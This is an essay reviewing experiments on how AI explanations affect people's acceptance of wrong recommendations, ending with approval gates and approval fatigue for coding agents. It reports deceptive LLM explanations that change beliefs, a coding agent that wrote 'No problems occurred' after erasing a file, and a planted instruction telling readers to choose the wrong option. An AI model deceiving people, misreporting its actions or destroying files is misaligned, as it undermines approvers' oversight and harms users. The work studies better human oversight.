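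If calling a forecast reliable counts as approving it, the judges approved 95.0% of the good forecasts and 70% of the bad ones without explanations, and 98.3% and 85% with them. Discrimination (d') hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.09, while response bias (c) moved from −1.08 to −1.58. The explanations made the judges more likely to approve both good and bad forecasts. Palod and colleagues found that real explanations can also make it harder for people to detect wrong answers.

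### How firm the evidence is

The best-supported finding is that empty explanations do not help people learn. In the Social Security study, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a year or more in average error between people who saw empty explanations and people who saw none. There is no good evidence that empty explanations make people more satisfied. They clearly raised stated trust in the diet app, where users were also promised a better result, but not on the maths website, which made no such promise.

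The evidence on acceptance is suggestive at best. It comes mainly from decisions about four salads and from a few dozen pupils choosing exercises, with little at stake in either case. If each person made one decision, an experiment would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70%. The experiments with empty explanations were all much smaller.

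None of these experiments reported acceptance separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. The chess and Social Security agents were always right, and neither the diet app nor the maths website had a wrong answer for users to accept. Empty explanations may well make people accept more of an AI's recommendations, but these experiments don't show how many of the additional recommendations accepted would be wrong.

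## Explanations and the acceptance of wrong AI recommendations

Experiments with real explanations provide more evidence about how often people accept wrong recommendations, because several of them measured it. Later papers often summarize the results as "explanations increase over-reliance", which can mean that people accept more of the AI's recommendations overall, accept more of its wrong recommendations, or get worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

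Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations and still help them tell right from wrong ones. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct recommendations from 60% to 80%, and of wrong ones from 50% to 55%. People accept more errors, but they also discriminate better, because the gap between the two rates grows from 10 points to 25. If explanations instead leave acceptance of correct recommendations at 60% and raise acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 60%, the gap disappears and people no longer tell the two apart.

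The effect on accuracy again depends on how often the AI is right. When there are only two possible answers,

change in accuracy = s × (rise in acceptance of correct recommendations) − (1 − s) × (rise in acceptance of wrong ones),

where s is the share of recommendations that are correct.

### An AI no more accurate than its users

Several early experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people using it. In one of them, people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made these participants follow the AI more often would have improved their results.

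Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right, compared with 85% to 87% and 67% for people in pilot studies. Participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but copying the AI's answers on the reviews was not enough to earn it.

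The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, no automated method produced reasonable explanations at the time, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Explanations did not improve overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, for example, participants got 89% right when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% right when they also saw highlights supporting its answer. Unaided participants got 82% right, so the AI did help on this task.

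When the AI was wrong, an explanation of its answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the gain came because people working alone easily avoided most of the mistakes the AI made on book reviews. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They also reported ignoring the AI more often in this task than in the others.

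This account is incomplete, because the group without explanations saw the same mistakes and received the same feedback. It could explain why everyone relied less on the AI for book reviews, but not why people with explanations did better than people without them. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the tasks may have mattered. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews, so one or two unusual reviews could have produced much of the 5% gain.

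The confidence score made this a demanding test for explanations, because even participants without explanations could see where nearly all the errors were. The AI got seven of the 25 beer reviews wrong when it was less confident, and one of the 25 wrong when it was more confident. The same was true of the book reviews. An approver who sees an agent's reason but no confidence score doesn't have this help.

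*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) later reanalysed the experiment and measured separately what participants lost by relying on the AI too much or too little and what they lost by failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The first loss was small, so an explanation that only made these participants more or less willing to accept the AI's answers would have helped them little. They needed help telling which answers were right.

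### Higher acceptance that improves accuracy

When an AI is more accurate than its users, accepting its advice more readily can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model that was right about 75% of the listings. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation.

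Participants given explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without (p = 0.007). They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% (p = 0.52). Their overall accuracy was 2.9 points higher, as the formula above predicts from these changes. Both groups were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice, with a d' of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them.

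The experiment therefore shows that explanations raised acceptance, but it does not establish whether people accepted more wrong advice. The confidence interval is compatible with the rejection rate for wrong advice falling from 40% to about 32% or rising to about 44%.

Higher acceptance helped because participants were bad at choosing when to overrule the AI. They rejected its advice in 30.5% of cases, and more than two-thirds of the rejected advice was correct. The group that received the most information got 66.9% of its decisions right and would still have done better by always following the AI's advice.

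Another part of the experiment comes close to testing placebic explanations. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two additional verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. They chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct.

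Participants still responded to the agreement. For listings on which the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Participants' ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice barely changed (d' went from 0.23 to 0.17), but they became much more willing to accept advice (c went from −0.43 to −0.76). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

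This was a fairly reasonable response, since two independent opinions that agree are usually better evidence than one. But these opinions came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had made agreement uninformative. The listings on which the verdicts agreed also included only eight wrong recommendations. Still, the result suggests that an approver might become less careful after reading that two of an agent's own checks agreed.

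Explanations do not always raise acceptance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared advice alone with advice plus explanations that pointed to important features, showed similar examples, or did both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations had a positive effect on any form of reliance.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that explanations increase acceptance of wrong answers. In the experiment, 308 participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

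Theta did not exist, and the researchers produced its responses by asking ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct. They gave it the right answer for some responses and the wrong answer for others. They report that the results resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they asked it only the question.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. The last two rows show the results of applying the signal detection formulas to those rates.

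| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Discrimination, d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Response bias, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

A negative d' means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how people would do on ordinary questions.

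Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%. The rise for wrong answers is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants accepted more errors when given explanations, but because acceptance of right answers rose slightly more, they did not become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

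Sources had a different effect. Without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, whereas made-up or irrelevant ones might only have made the answers look more trustworthy.

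Explanations may also have discouraged checking. Participants clicked on a source slightly less often when the response included an explanation (25.0% versus 28.2% when the AI was right), though this difference could be due to chance.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that revealed the error. The one for Brazil, for example, said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, 83% of those with a consistent one, and about 73% of those with none. Consistent explanations therefore increased acceptance of wrong answers more than explanations did on average. However, the contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from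 the rest in other ways.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems that gave people honest or deceptive assessments of information such as news headlines. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 23,840 observations from 1,192 participants. Deceptive assessments were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception.

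The comparison with honest explanations needs care because an honest assessment may often confirm what a person already believes, which leaves less room for their belief to change. Comparing deceptive assessments with and without an explanation avoids this problem and bears more directly on why people accept wrong recommendations. This comparison also applies to systems not designed to deceive, since a language model that argues for its own wrong answer can produce much the same text as one instructed to mislead.

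### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided arguments make people more willing to accept an answer, adding opposing arguments might help. Palod and colleagues tested this in the experiment in which one-sided explanations both informed and persuaded people. Participants judged whether each of an AI's answers was correct. The eight maths, physics and chemistry problems came from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, and the AI had answered half of them wrongly. The participants had finished high school, as the researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves.

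There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the AI's answer. The second saw its reasoning trace, the text the model generated while working out its answer, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards by a second model, that argued for the answer, and the fifth saw one that argued both for and against it.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d' | c |
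|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, while their response bias was almost the same. This is what a purely informative explanation should do. The reasoning trace improved discrimination by about as much, but it also made people more lenient, so they accepted as many wrong answers as those who saw no explanation.

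Palod and colleagues claim more in their abstract than these figures support. They write that arguments for and against an answer were the only explanations that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people judged 60.4% of the answers correctly whether they saw those arguments or the reasoning trace. They also write that traces increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct, but in the table traces increased it only for right answers. Recalculating from the paper's other accuracy figures gives an acceptance rate for wrong answers of about 55% with a trace and 53% without any explanation, which is still hardly a difference.

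Part of the confusion comes from the paper's main measure, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. When half the answers are wrong, this is

false trust = F / (H + F),

where H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. The measure falls if people accept more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones. This is what happened with the one-sided argument, which raised F from 54.2% to 58.0% but lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9%.

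Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, although their introduction reports that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust in that group to participants' lack of knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. But they recruited people with similarly limited knowledge for every group. If people judge better when they see an explanation, they have learned something from it.

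An approver's employer would probably care more about F than about false trust, because F determines how many of an agent's harmful proposals are approved. By F, one-sided arguments look slightly worse than no explanation, and arguments both for and against look better.

All of these differences in acceptance of wrong answers could be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point fall with arguments on both sides has a standard error of at least 7 points. The clearest changes in the table are the rises of about 14 points in acceptance of right answers with the trace and with the one-sided argument.

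Bansal and colleagues had already tested highlighting evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In the main experiment, however, people who saw evidence for both answers were no more accurate overall than people who saw evidence only for the AI's choice. Showing both sides only when the AI was unsure made people less likely to agree with its uncertain answers, but did not significantly improve accuracy either. Presenting arguments for and against is therefore a promising idea, but there is little evidence so far that it works.

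Participants might not have chosen the format that helped them most. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides and 57% for the reasoning trace. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they called it unhelpful. Confusing traces may have made people suspicious of bad answers, but people may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

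### When people could already spot the errors

In two other experiments, explanations seem to have made people worse at telling correct AI recommendations from wrong ones. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position, from 0 to 100. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

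Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too. One chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV showed it was above average. The researchers expected such mismatches to expose the errors.

Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not (p = 0.003), while the charts had little effect on how closely people followed accurate scores. The difference for wrong scores was small and came from an exploratory analysis of one kind of chart and one kind of error. Still, the pattern is consistent with worse discrimination, since people followed the algorithm more closely only where it was wrong. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising their ratings of their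 own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result, again from an exploratory analysis. Explanations increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants took longest when the explanations were extremely persuasive, so haste probably doesn't explain poor judgement in that group.

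Discrimination may have fallen in these experiments but not in Palod and colleagues' because it started higher. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants could read the CVs, and their ratings were on average 27 points away from the wrong scores but only 15 points from the accurate ones. In the study of persuasive explanations, people distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw the prediction alone. Palod and colleagues' participants were close to guessing without an explanation, so adding one could hardly make them worse.

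In Palod and colleagues' experiment, when participants said they knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80% of answers correctly without an explanation and between 62% and 79% with one, depending on its type. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 47% correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. Some of these subgroups were very small, so this is only a hint. If the pattern holds, explanations would do the most harm to the approvers an organisation most needs, those who can find the errors themselves.

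### Readers with and without experience of AI

Familiarity with AI may protect people differently than knowledge of the subject does. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it, shown as highlights in the data, a bar chart or text.

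When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Written explanations changed these rates most for people with no experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience who read the same kind of explanation switched 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

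Experienced users were therefore harder to mislead, but they also rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The comparison is descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues did not plan it in advance. Experience was also self-reported, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

The format of the explanation also seems to have mattered. Among people without AI experience, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none (plausible range 2 to 22). Highlighting had no clear effect, even though it was meant to convey the same information. However, the researchers tested the text and the bar chart in a later round with a different version of the AI, so the difference may not be due to format alone.

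Many participants did not read closely. In the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure probably overstates the inattention, because the case was the easiest of the 15 and the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw the test, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues also admit that they hid the instruction too well. People took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, which suggests that they saved their attention for cases that needed it. An approver who has not formed an opinion first has no disagreement to prompt a closer look.

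### What the meta-analyses measure

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles about tasks in which people choose among set options. XAI (explainable AI) is the field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do. People with AI support and explanations performed better than people with no support. In data from 7,706 participants, they performed only slightly better than people with AI support alone.

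Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which features had mattered, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the AI's answer. Haag's analysis included three times as many articles as an earlier one by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found no benefit from adding explanations to the AI's predictions.

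Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This fits the used-car experiment, in which participants improved when they followed the AI more often but never matched its performance.

All three meta-analyses pooled overall performance, which cannot show whether explanations lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time. Accuracy would rise by 3 points if people accepted 4 percentage points more of its correct recommendations and just as many wrong ones, or 12 points fewer of its wrong recommendations and just as many correct ones. It would rise by the same amount if they accepted 8 points more of its correct recommendations and 12 points more of its wrong ones. A meta-analysis of accuracy would treat these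 results as identical, although an approver in the last case would let through many more harmful actions.

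## When an explanation makes an error easier to check

In many of these experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task unaided. To judge a written argument for an LSAT answer, for example, participants had to read the question closely enough to answer it themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is why explanations often failed to stop people from accepting wrong answers. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should make people less likely to accept wrong answers when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

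### Weighing the effort of a check

A person given an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes almost no effort but lets errors through. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people choose, though not necessarily consciously, the option that seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

For an approver, a simple version of this rule is that checking pays when

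k < p × q × L,

where k is the cost of checking, p is how likely the approver thinks it is that the proposal is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and L is the loss from a wrong acceptance. The rule assumes that a check never makes the approver reject a sound proposal.

An explanation can lower k or raise q by giving the approver something to look up. It can also lower p just by sounding reassuring, which gives the approver less reason to check. A placebic explanation gives the approver nothing to look up, so it can only lower p.

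Suppose an AI system reads suppliers' invoices and proposes payments. It proposes to pay £2,520 on an invoice that actually comes to £2,320. It could justify this in either of two ways:

- "Pay £2,520, because that is the total due on this invoice."
- "Pay £2,520, because the invoice lists 12 chairs at £85 (£1,020), 4 desks at £310 (£1,240) and delivery at £60."

The first justification restates the proposal. The second lets the approver add up three numbers and find that the total is £200 too high.

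If 2% of the proposed totals are wrong, each error costs £200, and a check catches 90% of errors, then checking saves an average of £3.60 per invoice. If the approver's time costs 50p a minute and finding the invoice and adding it up takes five minutes, a check costs £2.50 and is worth doing. But if the first justification reassures the approver enough to halve their estimate of the error rate, the saving they expect falls to £1.80 and they stop checking. With the second justification, checking the sum takes half a minute and costs 25p, so even a reassured approver would find it worth doing.

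Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar rule for choosing between accepting an AI's answer and doing the task unaided. If a correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and doing the task takes effort worth λ, a person who wants the best average result will accept the AI's answer when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β).

If the effort is worth a tenth of the combined stakes, someone who would be right 84% of the time with that effort should still accept the answers of an AI that is right 75% of the time. Someone following a sensible policy will therefore accept some wrong answers. But γ and β are the stakes for the person deciding. If a £200 error costs the company £200 and the clerk nothing, the clerk has little reason to make a check that the company would want.

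### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with a total of 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of which one was correct. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

Some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit, either as a highlighted path or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Anyone who followed the highlighted path could see the error, but the written directions took much more work to trace.

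| What varied | Comparison | Wrong acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty, no explanation | Medium mazes against easy ones | Higher |
| Highlighted path, easy mazes | Path against no explanation | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path, medium mazes | Path against no explanation | No clear difference |
| Highlighted path, hard mazes | Path against no explanation | Lower |
| Difficulty of the explanation, medium and hard mazes | Highlighted path against written directions | Lower |
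| Reward, hard mazes | 50 cents per correct maze against 1 cent | Lower |

Most of this fits the theory. On easy mazes, people could find the exit themselves, so the path saved them little effort. On hard mazes it saved a lot, and accuracy also rose. General suspicion of the AI would probably not have raised accuracy, because four in five of its suggestions were right.

The result for medium mazes contradicted the researchers' prediction. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for the path to save much effort, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be. The comparison with written directions is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to the two formats at random.

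Written directions did no better or worse than no explanation. They were too tedious to check, but they did not make people more willing to accept wrong answers, as they would be expected to if any text in the form of a reason reassures people.

In a small exploratory study, the suggested path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong path. This shows that people will reject an answer when its error is obvious, but a system that could mark where the path crossed a wall could also have discarded the answer.

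In the last study, people were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path, which was easier to check, than for written directions. The difference was worth just under two cents.

Rewards can also change behaviour without improving decisions. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept an AI's answer or classify it themselves. With no bonus for working independently, people accepted the AI's answer without trying the task 50.5% of the time. That rate fell to 13.0% when they earned a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves, and to 19.9% when the bonus applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

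Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% without the bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The paper reports these differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with groups of 60 an ordinary test could not distinguish them from chance. Under the general bonus, the rate at which people chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer rose from 17% to 45%. Some said they did this for the money. If an organisation paid approvers for each check, they might similarly click "checked" more often without doing any more checking.

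### Explanations as a means of verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare the highlighted maze path to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even when finding it would take a very long time.

How much an explanation helps a reader check an answer depends less on its format than on what the reader can verify with it. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

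To support their claim, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification, and people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three, people working with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations.

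This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and some of those decisions were debatable. Two of the studies gave people an AI's reasons for its answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable only in the study where people could question the AI. That may be right, since a follow-up question can expose a weak answer. Still, a stricter test would classify the explanations before anyone knew how well they worked.

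They also distinguish verification from faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually produced the answer. The list of line items is useful to a person checking the invoice if it exposes the wrong total, whether or not the AI really added them up in that order. A perfectly faithful account of the model's millions of internal calculations would be useless to someone with a payment to approve.

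Checking a recommendation may also require information about the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that recommends one of three maze exits as the nearest and shows the route to it. The route proves that the exit is reachable, but only the routes to all three exits would show which is nearest. Similarly, an agent that recommends a supplier as the cheapest of three would need to give all three prices. This requirement is more specific than asking the agent to argue for and against its choice.

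### Explanations compared with the underlying evidence

People may be better able to check a claim with the evidence itself than with an AI's account of it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use the two together in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on claims such as "all tea bags contain harmful microplastics". For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two short documents the AI had relied on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right about four of the claims.

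One group saw reasons for the verdict, with references to the documents. Another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty, for example "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty." This restatement was close to a placebic explanation, though it lacked a "because".

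| | Restatement | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Accepted the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Decisions in which people reported using the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |

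People who saw reasons opened fewer documents, but they were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The reasons may have made checking easier, since they quoted or summarised the relevant passages. For example, on a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the reasons quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could do so within three years. The study could still have missed some harm, because people accepted wrong verdicts 4 points more often when they saw reasons for the verdict, and that rise is about one standard error.

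Participants in the control group reported using the restatement in about a third of their decisions. They rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7, slightly below the 5.12 rating for explanations that gave reasons for the verdict.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without it. Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the same study and adds that, across decisions, people accepted the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they did not. These figures combine right and wrong verdicts, so they show that people were more sceptical when they used the evidence, but not that they were better at finding errors. People may also have been more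 likely to consult the evidence when they already doubted a verdict.

Participants who trusted the system less reported using the evidence more (r = −0.29 between trust and use) and the explanations less (r = 0.26). The paper reports a positive correlation between trust and acceptance across all participants (0.425) but a negative one within each of the three groups. These results can't all be correct, because the groups had similar averages.

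All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on a source. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, which made them easier to consult than an external link. Participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and could choose "do more research" without having to do any. An approver with 40 requests waiting has less time, and refusing a request may create more work.

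### Missing, partial and unused checks

Many proposals can't be checked quickly. An approver can quickly confirm that Sunday's backup contains a copy of a folder, but not that nobody will ever need the folder. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where the outcome depends partly on chance and on facts that neither the AI nor the human has. Some checks can also show that an explanation is wrong without showing whether the answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may still be the right one, and the person has to solve the maze to find out.

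Even a check that looks complete may cover only some of the possible errors. If the AI had misread the price of a desk as £360, its list would add up to £2,520, and an approver who checked only the sum would approve the payment. An AI could also leave out a credit note that reduced the bill. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive, particularly when documents are longer than the short extracts in their study.

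A partial check can increase wrong acceptance. Suppose that half of the errors in the invoice example are addition mistakes and half are misread prices. Without a list, the approver spends five minutes on each invoice and misses 10% of the errors, so 0.2% of all payments are wrong. With a list, they spend half a minute checking the sum and catch 90% of the addition mistakes. About 1.1% of payments are still wrong, but the approver skips the full check because it would now save only £1.98 on average and cost £2.50. The list saves money overall, but more than five times as many wrong payments get through. The saving would not be worth it if the remaining errors were much more expensive than the ones the approver caught.

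People may also fail to use a helpful check, or use it badly. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) contrasts sources, which make an answer easier to verify, with explanations, which may only make it feel complete. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but some still relied too much on the chatbot, and some asked it to verify its own answer.

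In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. These people were more accurate than people working unaided by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by directing people to one hypothesis about a long text. On tedious tasks, people tended to take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

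## Approving the proposed actions of AI agents

An approval gate is a point where an AI agent must get a person's permission before it acts. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's commands on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact. The model writes a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and the harness checks it against rules that allow some commands, block others and leave the rest to the user. When the decision is left to the user, the agent waits while the screen shows the command, sometimes with a description or a reason. If the user approves, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model, which proposes its next step. A session can involve hundreds of these steps.

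Judging an agent's request is different from judging a finished answer, which was the task in most experiments on AI explanations. Requests keep coming, so an approver's occasional mistakes add up:

harmful actions carried out = number of requests × share that are harmful × F,

where F is again the share of harmful proposals that the approver approves. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, an approver with an F of 0.5 lets a harmful action through about once every 20 days. The approver is also usually the person who gave the agent its task, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out. They want the work finished, and each refusal delays it.

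An approver also has to predict what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that assembles a program from its parts. If one of those parts comes from an attacker, the command can read the user's private login key. The prompt looks the same either way, so reading it more carefully would not help. A mistake may also be permanent. Of the file misuse reports Zhong and colleagues collected that gave enough detail to tell, 40% involved unrecoverable damage.

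The agent writes much of what the approver reads. Many people cannot tell from a raw command what will happen when it runs. A plain-language description is easier to follow but may not match the command. In one of the reports, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some experienced developers still treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

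### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem is older than AI agents. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) warned in *Android Permissions Remystified* that if phones asked for permission too often in harmless situations, users might come to approve everything.

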